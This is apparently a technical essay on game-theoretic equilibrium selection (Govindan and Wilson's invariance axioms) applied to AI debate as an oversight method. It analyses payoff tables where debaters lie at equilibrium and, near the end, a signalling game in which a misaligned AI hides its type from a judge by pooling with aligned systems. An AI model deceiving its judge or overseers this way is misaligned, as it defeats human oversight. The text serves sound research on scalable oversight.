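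Govindan and Wilson measure this robustness with the index, a whole number that fixed-point theory assigns to each component (connected set) of equilibria. The indices of all the components in a game add up to 1. If a component has a nonzero index, there will still be an equilibrium near it after any sufficiently small change in payoffs. An index of zero does not guarantee this. In their example, (3, 6) has an index of 1 in the smaller game and 0 in the larger one, and (4, 3) has the reverse.

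### Weakly and strongly irrelevant strategies

Govindan and Wilson therefore require more than equal outcomes. They call added strategies weakly irrelevant if all of the added strategies are weakly dominated, adding them leaves the payoffs of the original strategies unchanged, and the larger game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. Middle does not qualify because it is not dominated and creates new equilibria.

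The condition on equilibria is needed because adding even a weakly dominated strategy can create a new equilibrium. Suppose Sam can at first only accept what Ruth publishes. Her best choice is to publish the true finding, and that is the only equilibrium. If we then let him dispute the finding, the new option is weakly dominated, but it adds the equilibrium in which his threat to dispute keeps Ruth silent. Adding a strictly dominated strategy never creates a new equilibrium, since no equilibrium can include that strategy and it doesn't improve on anyone's original choice.

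Ruth's fabricated finding is strictly dominated by silence, so it is weakly irrelevant, even though adding it made sequential equilibrium permit silence.

Strong irrelevance rules out such cases. The additions must be weakly irrelevant, and there must also be a translation that turns each combination of strategies in the larger game into a combination of original strategies. Each player must rank their own original strategies in the same order against a combination and its translation.

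In symbols, let *G* be the original game and *Ḡ* the larger one. The translation *f* leaves combinations of original strategies as they are. Let *σ̄* be any combination in the larger game that is close to the original strategies, and let *σ*ₙ and *τ*ₙ be two of player *n*'s original strategies. The subscript −*n* stands for everyone except player *n*. The condition is that

*Ḡ*ₙ(*σ*ₙ, *σ̄*₋ₙ) ≥ *Ḡ*ₙ(*τ*ₙ, *σ̄*₋ₙ) exactly when *G*ₙ(*σ*ₙ, *f*₋ₙ(*σ̄*)) ≥ *G*ₙ(*τ*ₙ, *f*₋ₙ(*σ̄*)).

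The translation must also be multilinear, meaning that it maps a random mixture of one player's strategies to the same mixture of their translations.

The fabricated finding has no translation. Sam prefers to dispute if Ruth fabricates, but no mixture of her original moves gives him that preference, because he is indifferent if she stays silent and prefers to accept if she publishes. Adding a second way to publish the true finding, one that takes Ruth more effort but looks the same to Sam, would be strongly irrelevant. She would never choose it, but if she did, he would want to respond exactly as he does to the ordinary way.

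In two-player games, essentially all strongly irrelevant strategies are duplicates from the opponent's point of view that give their owner a lower payoff. With three or more players, Govindan and Wilson let the translation of one player's strategy depend on what the others do, and they require the rankings to match only near the original strategies. Matching there is enough because the beliefs behind an equilibrium come from small departures from it.

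Govindan and Wilson turn each definition into an axiom. Axiom D requires a theory to select the same solutions before and after someone adds weakly irrelevant strategies. Axiom D* is weaker because it requires this only for strongly irrelevant ones. Both of the rows that broke player 2's indifference in the one-row game are weakly irrelevant, so under Axiom D all three games must have the same solutions, and players must sometimes be allowed to use weakly dominated strategies. Govindan and Wilson prefer Axiom D* partly because this violates admissibility, which they regard as the more fundamental expression of rationality. They also object that Axiom D applies whether or not the players could hold comparable beliefs before and after the addition, while in applications the plausible equilibria often differ from the implausible ones only in the beliefs that support them.

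### Players who join from outside

The same problem arises when someone joins a game. Suppose two gamblers bet on whether Ruth will publish. Their winnings depend on what Ruth and Sam do, but Ruth's and Sam's payoffs don't depend on the bets. *The small worlds axiom for stable equilibria* (Mertens, 1992) addresses such cases. As Hillas and Kohlberg explain it, the axiom applies when the payoffs of some players, the insiders, don't depend on what the other players do. The insiders' self-enforcing behaviour should then be the same whether we analyse the whole game or only theirs. Mertens proved that his stable sets satisfy the axiom. A related condition, decomposition, covers groups that have no effect on one another, such as groups playing different games in different rooms. Solving their games together should give the same result as solving them separately.

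It can be hard to tell whether a player is an outsider. Hillas and Kohlberg call the notion of a "strategic dummy" elusive. A third player might have no influence on one game between two others but face them in a second game, with a random draw determining which game takes place. The third player is then irrelevant in only one branch of the larger game.

Govindan and Wilson (2012), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games*, combined outside players and duplicate strategies in one concept, embedding. An outsider may affect what an insider's additional strategies do, as long as the insider can still carry out every original strategy without interference. For instance, Ruth might be able to delegate her decision to an agent, who then publishes the true finding or stays silent. The agent's choice matters to Sam if she delegates. But she can still make either choice herself,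 and delegating adds no outcome that she couldn't bring about alone.

The 2025 paper goes further and admits outsiders who could interfere but never do so in equilibrium. The larger game strongly embeds the original one if it meets these conditions:

1. Whatever the insiders do, every equilibrium among the outsiders uses only a certain restricted set of their strategies.
2. While the outsiders keep to that set, each insider can still bring about every original strategy.
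3. Even if the outsiders stray slightly from the set, the insiders rank their choices as they would in the original game after translation.

For a weak embedding, the third condition needs to hold only when the outsiders keep to the restricted set. If they leave it by mistake, the consequences for the insiders may have no counterpart in the original game. Axiom I* requires the solutions of the original game to be the translated solutions of any game that strongly embeds it, and Axiom I requires the same for weak embeddings. I* is less demanding than I, just as D* is less demanding than D.

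Govindan and Wilson use the following pair of outsiders, here called Ann and Bob, to show what strong embedding allows:

| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Top | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann plays Middle | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ann plays Bottom | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

Bob chooses without knowing whether Ann has played Middle or Bottom. In every equilibrium she takes the safe 2, because if she favoured Middle or Bottom, Bob would choose the column that gives her 0. She stays at Top only if he plays Left with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. He will mix only if both columns give him the same expected payoff. If he assigns probability *m* to Middle once Ann has given up the safe 2, Left gives him 2(1 − *m*) and Right gives him *m*, so *m* must be 2/3.

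If Ann plays Middle, the true finding appears in print whatever Ruth decides, and if Ann plays Bottom, the fabricated one does. Ann never overrides Ruth in equilibrium, and if she did so by mistake, Sam would face a kind of finding he already has to consider. The larger game therefore strongly embeds Ruth and Sam's original game. If Bottom instead released a third document with unrelated payoffs for Sam, the embedding would be only weak.

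### The theorem

A solution is a closed and connected set of Nash equilibria, and a theory must select at least one solution for every finite game. The remaining axiom, Axiom B, concerns sensible play throughout the game tree. It requires every solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, Eric van Damme's refinement of sequential equilibrium. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player chooses an action at each decision that is optimal when the other players may make very small mistakes, and ignores the chance of making later mistakes of their own.

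Theorem 6.1 shows that stability in Mertens's sense satisfies Axioms B, D* and I*. It also shows that, in a generic extensive-form game, every solution selected by a solution concept that satisfies these axioms contains a stable set. All equilibria in a connected set lead to the same outcome in such a game, so a solution concept that satisfies the axioms can select only stable outcomes.

None of the axioms refers to stable sets or requires a solution to survive every pattern of mistakes. That requirement comes from the added players and moves, as Ruth and Sam's game shows. Suppose a theory selects silence, which depends on Sam suspecting that a published finding would be fabricated. Ann and Bob are already in the game, and in equilibrium Bob must think Middle twice as likely as Bottom. If a finding could appear only through Ann's mistakes, Sam would think it true with probability 2/3 and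 accept it. But he could still suspect that Ruth had fabricated it through a mistake of her own.

To close this gap, we add a strategy for Ruth that pays her slightly less than silence, say 1.99. For everyone else it has the same effect as Ann's Bottom, so the fabricated finding appears and Bob gets his payoffs for Bottom. This strategy is strongly irrelevant. We then draw the tree so that Ruth first decides whether to stay silent and then chooses among her other options. At the second decision, fabricating directly earns her at most 1, so it is never her best choice. Nearly every accidental fabrication therefore uses the new strategy, which Bob counts as Bottom. Since he must still think Middle twice as likely as Bottom, Sam must think a published finding at least twice as likely to be true as fabricated. Sam therefore accepts, Ruth prefers to publish, and silence is no longer a sensible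 equilibrium. A theory that selects silence must therefore violate one of the axioms.

With only two players, adding duplicates is enough, as the coin toss in the previous section showed. Govindan and Wilson needed more than duplicates for games with more players, where nothing links one player's mistakes to another's. They illustrate this with the Beer–Quiche game, a standard signalling example, treating the two types of sender as separate players.

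The general proof is similar. If a solution contains no stable set, some continuous rule takes each pattern of mistakes, together with the nearby equilibria it supports, and returns a different pattern. Govindan and Wilson build a game around this rule. One outsider chooses a pattern of mistakes, which the added strategies impose on the original players. A second outsider does best by following the rule, and the first does best by matching the second. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium in the solution, both would have to succeed, but they can't because the rule never returns the pattern it was given. So the solution violates Axiom B in this larger game, even though all the additions are irrelevant under the other two axioms.

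The 2025 theorem improves on the 2006 theorem described in the previous section. Like Govindan and Wilson's *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria* (2004), the 2006 theorem required a sensible equilibrium for every pattern of small mistakes, and a sceptic could reply that this nearly assumes the conclusion. The 2025 theorem requires only that each solution contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, but it makes a stronger assumption about which additions are irrelevant. Someone who doubts the new theorem will probably have to doubt that assumption, since requiring a single sensible equilibrium is modest.

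None of the three axioms follows from the other two. Selten's perfect equilibrium, applied to the payoff table, satisfies both invariance axioms but can permit unreasonable play at later points in the tree. To show that each invariance axiom is also needed, Govindan and Wilson construct theories that select stable sets everywhere except in one game and the relevant family of its enlargements. These theories are artificial, but the issue also arises in practice with a recent refinement. In one game, Dilmé's sequentially stable outcomes include a safe option that forward induction rules out, but exclude it once two successive choices are merged into a single three-way choice.

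### What the stronger axioms select

With Axioms D and I in place of D* and I*, each solution of the reduced normal form of a generic game must instead be a component with a nonzero index, which Govindan and Wilson call essential. An essential component has to withstand all small changes in payoffs, while a stable set only has to withstand those that come from mistakes in strategy. Every essential component contains a stable set, but a stable set can also lie in a component whose index is zero.

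Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a game of van Damme's in which this difference affects the prediction. Player 1 can take a safe 2 or enter a contest:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 enters and plays U | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 enters and plays D | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

The equilibrium with payoffs (3, 3) has an index of 1, which leaves 0 for the component in which player 1 stays out. A theory that selects only essential components must therefore predict (3, 3). But the other component contains two separate stable sets, so staying out is also consistent with stability. In one set, player 1 is unsure whether player 2 would play L or C, and in the other, whether player 2 would play C or R. Hillas and Kohlberg suspect that each set is well behaved and that their indices cancel out. They see "something unwarranted" in rejecting an outcome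 for that reason. Van Damme would reject staying out for a different reason, which is that (3, 3) is the only equilibrium of the contest that makes entry worthwhile for player 1.

The stronger axioms therefore make predictions invariant to more kinds of additions and can exclude more outcomes, but they require a theory to permit weakly dominated strategies. Govindan and Wilson prefer stability for this reason, although they note that other theorists may prefer essentiality.

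### Limits of the theorem

The theorem applies only to finite games with generic payoffs at the ends of the tree. This restriction matters because stability and ordinary backward induction can give different outcomes when payoffs tie. Govindan and Wilson repeat an example from Mertens in which both players see every move and backward induction has player 1 end the game at once, with payoffs of (0, 0). Because of ties, the game's only stable set includes a continuous range of other outcomes. Debates that end in a win or a loss have many ties, as the next section explains.

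Govindan and Wilson do not know how to extend the result to all finite games, and they are not certain that stability is the right concept there. They proposed a weaker condition in an earlier paper, *Metastable Equilibria*. Under this condition, in every game that embeds the original, the solution must stay close to an equilibrium after any small change in the players' best replies. Metastable and stable sets coincide in generic extensive-form games but can differ elsewhere. Even in the generic case, the theorem guarantees only that a solution contains a stable set, and the solution may contain much more. The 2012 result for two players also assumed admissibility, so the solutions themselves had to be stable. With more players, adding admissibility doesn't help. Requiring solutions to be as small as possible would strengthen the theorem, but Govindan and Wilson reject this requirement because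 it has no basis in rational choice.

Govindan and Wilson also admit they don't know whether these exact versions of the invariance axioms are necessary. This is a weakness because the definition of strong irrelevance includes several technical conditions, and people who agree that framing shouldn't matter could still disagree about the details.

Govindan and Wilson call checking stability in an application "a forbidding task" because of the topology in Mertens's definition. For most cases they suggest an approximation: applying invariance, forward induction and the repeated deletion of dominated strategies, keeping only connected sets of equilibria that avoid dominated strategies, and trying to eliminate some of these sets by testing them against mistakes that are plausible in the setting. If one plausible pattern of mistakes leaves no equilibrium near a set, the set is not stable, but a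 set that survives a few patterns may still be unstable.

### A test for added options and agents

These definitions suggest a series of questions to ask about anything that someone adds to a game:

1. **Do the original strategies still work as before?** Each original player must be able to use every old strategy, with the same payoffs as long as nobody uses the addition.
2. **Does anyone have a reason to use the addition?** A new strategy should be a duplicate or a dominated one. A new agent's ability to interfere should go unused in every equilibrium among the new agents, whatever the original players do.
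3. **Are the original equilibria the same?** The addition should neither create new ones nor remove old ones.
4. **Would a mistake involving the addition teach the others anything new?** Each of the other players should rank their replies to it as they would rank their replies to some old strategy or mixture.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is unfavourable, the game itself has changed, so the axioms do not require the prediction to stay the same. Whether the outcome survives then depends on the protocol's robustness. If only the fourth answer is unfavourable, the addition is weakly irrelevant, like the fabricated finding. A theory's prediction may then reasonably change, but the analyst should find out which new belief caused the change. If all four answers are favourable and the prediction still changes, the theory is at fault.

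In a two-player zero-sum debate, the fourth question is easier to pass than it may seem. Suppose one debater can reword an argument so that it wins two percentage points less often, whatever the opponent replies. The opponent gains two points with every reply, so the opponent's ranking of replies doesn't change and the rewording is strongly irrelevant. If the rewording is weaker against only one reply, it may change that ranking, and the opponent must then prepare for a new possibility. When the judge is a fixed rule, only the debaters' rankings matter. When the judge is a player, the judge's ranking of verdicts must also stay the same, which is harder to ensure because a new argument can change what the judge believes.

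## The original debate game with two debaters

The first debate protocol is the easiest to test against added strategies, because it has so few rules. In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, a debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
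5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

The judge follows a fixed rule, such as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing, and is not a player in the game. In one example, the debaters are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, a single line of argument can show which answer can be defended against objections.

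### The 2018 claims and what came later

Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting. They hoped that, where lying is harder, debaters would be honest at equilibrium, self-play training could find and stay near an approximate equilibrium, and the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

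They also drew an analogy with complexity theory. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. A debate of moderate length can then settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below a million. Alice states the total and how many of those primes are below half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Alice can be sure of winning only if she starts with the true total.

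But Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted, and the theorem assumes he can find out. Later theory concentrated on this assumption, partly because of obfuscated arguments, in which a false conclusion rests on an error that neither debater can locate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires that the debater with the correct answer have a winning strategy that runs within a time limit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* asks for honesty in the global equilibrium and adds that this must also hold for debaters with realistic computational limits. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research should start from what models can learn, instead of concluding from the PSPACE result, as it says is tempting, that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. Irving and colleagues had themselves warned that the result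 was only an analogy.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, one debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 88.9% of the debates when the liar had to name a digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar did not have to.

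This experiment assigned the roles, so it did not test whether debaters would choose to be honest, but its results give a hint. For each image, the researchers tried all nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The liar won on roughly one image in nine. On those images, a debater free to choose its answer would have done better to lie if its opponent was honest.

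### Why useless strategies don't change the value

Suppose that one debater gains a strategy that duplicates or is dominated by what it already has. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every two-player zero-sum game with a finite payoff table has a value *v* (*Patience of Matrix Games*, 2012). The first player has a mixed strategy *x*\* that earns at least *v* on average whatever the second player does, and the second player has a mixed strategy *y*\* that holds the first player's average to at most *v*.

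Let *A* be the table of the first player's payoffs, and add a new row *r*. Because the new row is a duplicate or dominated, some mixture *z* of the old rows does at least as well against every column *j*:

*r*ⱼ ≤ (*zA*)ⱼ.

For a duplicate, the two sides are equal in every column. The value of the larger game is still *v*, for two reasons:

- The first player can still use *x*\*, and the second player has no new columns to use against it. The value is therefore at least *v*.
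- The second player can still use *y*\*. Every old row earns at most *v* against it, so the mixture *z* does too, and the new row earns no more than *z*. The value is therefore at most *v*.

The same argument, with the roles reversed, applies when a column is added. The result is well known, and *On two solution concepts in a class of multicriteria games* (2014) uses this property as an axiom to characterise minimax payoffs for a wider class of games. The proof also shows that *x*\* and *y*\* remain optimal, so every old equilibrium is still an equilibrium. If the new row is only weakly dominated, there may be new equilibria, but all the equilibria, old and new, have the same value.

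### A value of one half, honest or not

A debate is symmetric if the debaters could swap places without changing either one's prospects. The 2018 game is not quite symmetric because one debater speaks first, and in the digit experiment the debater who moved second had an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggested having both debaters speak at the same time, or holding two debates with the order reversed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* randomises the order instead. Replacing each exchange of arguments with its value then leaves a symmetric table of answers, in which each entry depends on how one answer fares against another when both debaters argue as well as they can.

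If payoffs are chances of winning, the value of any symmetric debate is one half. If the first debater had a strategy that guaranteed more than one half, the second could use the same strategy to guarantee just as much, but their chances of winning can't add up to more than 1. So neither debater can guarantee more than one half, and since their best guarantees must add up to 1, each can guarantee exactly one half.

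This argument does not depend on the truth, so it applies equally to a judge who is always right, one who is always wrong and one who prefers the longer answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* gives an extreme case. The question is whether an odd number of certain features of the world are switched on, and the correct answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The debaters reveal one feature at a time, and each does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. While any relevant feature stays hidden, the judge considers yes and no equally likely. If there are more relevant features than one debater can reveal alone, the only optimal answer is ½, which is always wrong, even though the game's value is the same as in an honest debate.

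When the rules assign the sides, the value of the game depends on the truth. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, one player always argues that a statement is true and the other that it is false. The side with the correct answer can expect the higher payoff, and adding a useless strategy can't change which side has the advantage. In the 2018 game, however, the debaters choose their own sides, and the value is one half whichever answers they choose.

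### One right answer and one wrong answer

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the judge prefers the right one with probability *p* when the debaters disagree. If they agree, the judge tosses a coin. The table gives the row debater's chance of winning:

| | Opponent gives the right answer | Opponent gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1/2 | *p* |
| Wrong answer | 1 − *p* | 1/2 |

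If *p* is above one half, the right answer is better against either reply, since 1/2 is more than 1 − *p* and *p* is more than 1/2. Honesty therefore strictly dominates lying, and both debaters are honest in the only equilibrium, so no refinement is needed. If *p* is below one half, both inequalities reverse and lying strictly dominates.

If *p* is exactly one half, every entry is 1/2 and the two answers are duplicates. An invariant theory must treat them as a single answer, so it has no basis for predicting the right one over the wrong one. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) defines this kind of invariance to mean that copying an action must not change how often players use their other actions, though the copies may split the copied action's probability in any way. Here that allows any mixture of truth and lies. A theory could predict honesty only by using the label "right",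 which doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

Judges can come close to this case in practice. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared standard debate with a procedure in which the models work together to locate their disagreement. Non-expert models judged correctly 49.2% of the time after a standard debate and 62.1% after the collaborative procedure. The 49.2% is an average, so *p* could be well above one half on some questions, where debaters would have a strict incentive to be honest, and well below one half on others, where they would have a strict incentive to lie.

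When *p* is one half, an answer that nobody would give can tip the prediction, as the useless rows did in the previous section. Suppose the debaters can also give an absurd answer, and the judge picks winners as follows:

| | Opponent: right | Opponent: wrong | Opponent: absurd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Absurd | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The absurd answer is strictly dominated, so the equilibria are the same as before. But the right answer now weakly dominates the wrong one, because it does better if the opponent gives the absurd answer by mistake. A theory that rules out weakly dominated strategies therefore predicts honesty. If we swap 90% with 80% and 10% with 20%, the same theory predicts lying.

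*A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (2025) has an axiom that forbids such changes by requiring the solutions to stay the same when strictly dominated strategies are removed. Govindan and Wilson's preferred axiom allows them. The absurd answer is weakly but not strongly irrelevant, because it gives the opponent a reason to prefer one of two previously equal answers. Allowing the change seems reasonable for players who make mistakes, but it is a poor foundation for a safety argument. The judge still can't tell the right answer from the plausible wrong one, and the difference between 90% and 80% comes from how the judge treats nonsense.

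### A second wrong answer

Now suppose that the right answer beats the first wrong answer 70% of the time. With only those two answers available, honesty strictly dominates. Then one of the models discovers a second wrong answer, which beats the right answer 60% of the time and ties with the first wrong answer:

| | Opponent: right | Opponent: first wrong | Opponent: second wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
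| Right | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| First wrong | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Second wrong | 60% | 50% | 50% |

We solve the game by looking for mixed strategies that win at least half the time against each of the three replies. Let *r*, *a* and *b* be the probabilities of giving the right answer, the first wrong answer and the second wrong answer.

Against the second wrong answer, the chance of winning is 0.4*r* + 0.5(*a* + *b*), or 0.5 − 0.1*r*. This reaches one half only if *r* is 0, so an optimal strategy never gives the right answer. With *r* at 0, the chance of winning against the right answer is 0.3*a* + 0.6*b*, which is at least one half only if *a* is at most 1/3. Either wrong answer wins half the time against the first wrong answer, so that case adds no restriction.

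In every equilibrium, each debater gives the second wrong answer at least two thirds of the time and the first wrong answer otherwise. The second wrong answer weakly dominates the first, so a theory that excludes weakly dominated strategies predicts only the second. The new option changes the prediction from honesty to lying, but the value is still one half.

The new answer fails the test for irrelevance. The old answers work as before, but both debaters have a reason to use the new one because it wins 60% of the time against an honest opponent, up from 50%. Once it is available, the original equilibrium no longer holds. An invariant theory should therefore change its prediction, and the fault lies with the protocol, which is not robust to this addition.

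An experiment could easily miss the problem if it required one debater to be honest and randomly assigned one of the two wrong answers to the other. The honest debater would win 55% of the time, which would look like modest support for debate, even though no debater that could choose its answer would be honest at equilibrium. Irving and colleagues avoided this by letting the liar use its best digit.

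The protocol is safe from new answers if the right answer beats each wrong answer more than half the time. An optimal strategy must win at least half the time against an honest opponent. Every wrong answer wins less often than that, so a strategy that sometimes lies isn't optimal, however the wrong answers fare against one another. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every wrong answer a model might find, including the most persuasive.

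### Wins, losses and ties

Govindan and Wilson proved that, in generic games, a theory that satisfies their axioms can select only stable outcomes. "Generic" here requires that each player's payoff at each ending can vary separately, and even then the theorem may fail for a small exceptional set of payoffs. A debate with a win-or-lose verdict has only two possible payoffs, shared among an enormous number of endings. Finer scores would not fully solve this, because one debater's payoff would still determine the other's. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for debate.

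The axioms still apply to every finite game, and stability still satisfies them. But some other theory might also satisfy them and select an unstable outcome in a debate. A more practical difficulty is that a connected set of equilibria no longer has to lead to a single outcome. When *p* is one half in the two-answer table, the honest and dishonest equilibria belong to the same connected set, so we can't predict from that set whether the debaters will lie.

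If the table of answers has no troublesome ties, we may not need the theorem. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) explains why almost every zero-sum table has a unique equilibrium. If a zero-sum game has two equilibria, the players can also mix between them, which gives infinitely many. But a table without special coincidences has only finitely many equilibria, so it must have exactly one, and we don't need a refinement to choose among them.

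Brandl and Brandt also cite a 1997 theorem by Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton that covers some win-or-lose games. If, for every pair of different answers, the judge always prefers the same one, the symmetric table has a unique equilibrium even though its payoffs repeat. But that equilibrium may not be honest. Suppose the right answer always beats wrong answer A, A always beats wrong answer B, and B always beats the right answer. The debaters are then playing rock-paper-scissors, and in equilibrium each gives a wrong answer two thirds of the time.

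The three-answer table above has infinitely many equilibria because the two wrong answers tie. If the second wrong answer beats the first 51% of the time, both debaters always give the second. If the first beats the second 51% of the time, each debater gives the right answer about 3% of the time, the first wrong answer 32% and the second 65%. The equilibria in these two cases are close to opposite ends of the range of equilibria in the tied game. In the tied game, stability selects only the second wrong answer, because that answer does better if the opponent gives the right answer by mistake. Essentiality keeps the whole range, because it must also allow for small changes in the judge's preferences. The difference hardly matters for the protocol's safety, since the debaters almost always give a wrong answer in either case.

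Irving and colleagues considered letting the judge award scores between −1 and 1, for a different reason. A debater who is losing and cares only about the verdict may take wild risks, just as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. Misleading the judge could be one such risk. Finer scores would also break many exact ties, but breaking a tie in theory may have little effect in training. If *p* is 0.501, honesty strictly dominates and every reasonable theory predicts it. Yet it would take nearly a million debates to estimate *p* to within 0.001 with 95% confidence, so the difference would give a model very little incentive to be honest.

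### Demski, Shah and the case for many equilibria

Abram Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* concerns debates in which every argument seems to have a convincing reply. The post recommends a scoring rule that is not zero-sum, to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. In a later correction, Demski concedes that the post offers little reason to prefer that rule. If a dishonest debater really can argue forever, a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. The correction does not affect the post's warning that a debate may have many equilibria.

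The post assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. After each turn, the speaker earns 1 point if the judge finds that the new statement defeats the previous one, and the other debater loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no more points. Suppose the debate stops after any turn with probability *s*, and that an honest opponent will refute a lie if the debate continues. If the defeated debater lost only 1 point, a lie would earn 1 − (1 − *s*) = *s* on average, so lying would always be worth trying. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1, which is negative when *s* is below one half. Demski concluded that honesty is an equilibrium, since a debater with nothing true left to say would rather concede than lie. But if honest arguments also have replies that fool the judge, neither honesty nor lying is clearly safer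 against an unknown opponent, and other equilibria may exist.

Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the larger penalty could protect liars. Suppose Alice opens with a lie, and Bob knows a true rebuttal that Alice could answer with another convincing lie. If Bob made the rebuttal, he would gain 1 point and then lose 2, so he prefers to concede at once, and the first lie goes unchallenged. Irving and colleagues had a related worry about abandoning zero-sum rewards, which was that two debaters who are both rewarded for seeming honest can agree on false statements that sound consistent.

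Shah argued that honesty can be an equilibrium of an ordinary zero-sum debate. Suppose the true answer rests on a finite tree of smaller claims, and the opponent has to dispute one of them at each step. With no limit on length, the debate eventually reaches a claim that the judge can check, so an honest debater in a symmetric game can win at least half the time. Honesty is therefore optimal, since the value of the game is one half, but this argument doesn't rule out a dishonest strategy that also wins half the time. Shah thought honesty would be the only equilibrium if misleading replies always ran out before the debate ended, because the honest debater would then have the last word.

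Shah claimed that if every argument has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. Nothing in the game would then distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones, so any honest policy would have a dishonest counterpart that does equally well. This is a larger version of the table with *p* equal to one half. Demski accepted the argument, which is in effect an appeal to invariance.

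Demski had also pointed out that honesty can be a weak equilibrium in a zero-sum debate where the debaters take turns. Once the first debater has given the true answer, the second may lose nothing by lying instead of conceding. A debater who lied only to avoid conceding would then do as well as a fully honest one, and better whenever the opponent missed a rebuttal.

Shah and Demski still differed over what to assume. Shah suggested assuming that debaters can't always find a convincing dishonest reply. This is an assumption about the game itself, and if it gives the right answer an advantage over every wrong one, all reasonable theories will predict honesty. Demski preferred to assume only that such replies are harder to find during training, even if they always exist. In that case honest and dishonest equilibria can have identical payoffs, and the prediction depends on how the models learn.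 Demski suggested that models that had learned to be honest might stay honest, because a model wouldn't benefit from lying unless a single training step taught it everything it needed to lie successfully.

Irving and colleagues described how training might cycle between honesty and lying. Two debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies, but once neither lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how. One then returns to lying and wins for a while. Training against earlier versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles, though Irving and colleagues noted that it is not guaranteed to work.

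## A judge who draws conclusions from what is said

In the original debate game, the judge was a fixed rule, so equilibrium refinements had little effect. A judge who is a player has to infer what each move reveals about the system that made it. An equilibrium can then depend entirely on what the judge would believe after an unexpected move. The Alignment Project's agenda includes a question of this kind, about how debate protocols work when AI systems with their own objectives choose what to reveal.

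Economists study such beliefs with signalling games. In these games, a sender has private information, called a type, and makes a choice. A receiver sees the choice but not the type, and responds. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) applies this model to AI oversight and adds a step in which the sender may act again after the receiver decides.

The best-known example is the Beer–Quiche game from *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987). The sender is either strong or weak and has beer or quiche for breakfast. The receiver sees the breakfast and decides whether to start a fight, which is worthwhile only against a weak sender. Strong senders prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding the fight.

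### An optional examination

The same game can describe oversight; this recasting is an illustration made for this text. An AI system is aligned with probability 0.9 and misaligned with probability 0.1. The system knows its type and the judge does not. It accepts or skips an optional examination, and the judge sees only that choice before trusting or restricting it. Trust is worth 2 to either type. An aligned system gets 1 more for taking the examination, and a misaligned one gets 1 more for skipping it:

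| | Accepts, judge trusts | Accepts, judge restricts | Skips, judge trusts | Skips, judge restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Misaligned | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The judge gets 1 for trusting an aligned system or restricting a misaligned one, and 0 otherwise. The judge therefore trusts any system that is more likely than not to be aligned. For now, the examination has no results, so the judge can learn only from the decision to take it.

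The two types can't make different choices in equilibrium. If only aligned systems accepted, the judge would restrict those that skipped, and a misaligned system could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by accepting. If only misaligned systems accepted, the judge would restrict those that accepted, and a misaligned system would do better to skip. Random choices produce no further outcomes, which leaves two pooling equilibria, in which both types make the same choice.

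**Both accept.** The judge learns nothing from acceptance, so it still thinks the system is 90% likely to be aligned and trusts it. An aligned system gets 3, its maximum. A misaligned system gets 2 and has no reason to skip as long as the judge would restrict a skipper at least half the time. The judge is willing to do so after concluding that a skipper is probably misaligned.

When aligned and misaligned systems both skip the examination, the judge again learns nothing and trusts the system. A misaligned system gets 3 and an aligned one gets 2. The aligned system would get 3 by accepting if the judge then trusted it, so this equilibrium requires the judge to respond to an acceptance by restricting the system at least half the time. The judge must therefore raise its probability of misalignment from 10% to at least 50% when a system accepts.

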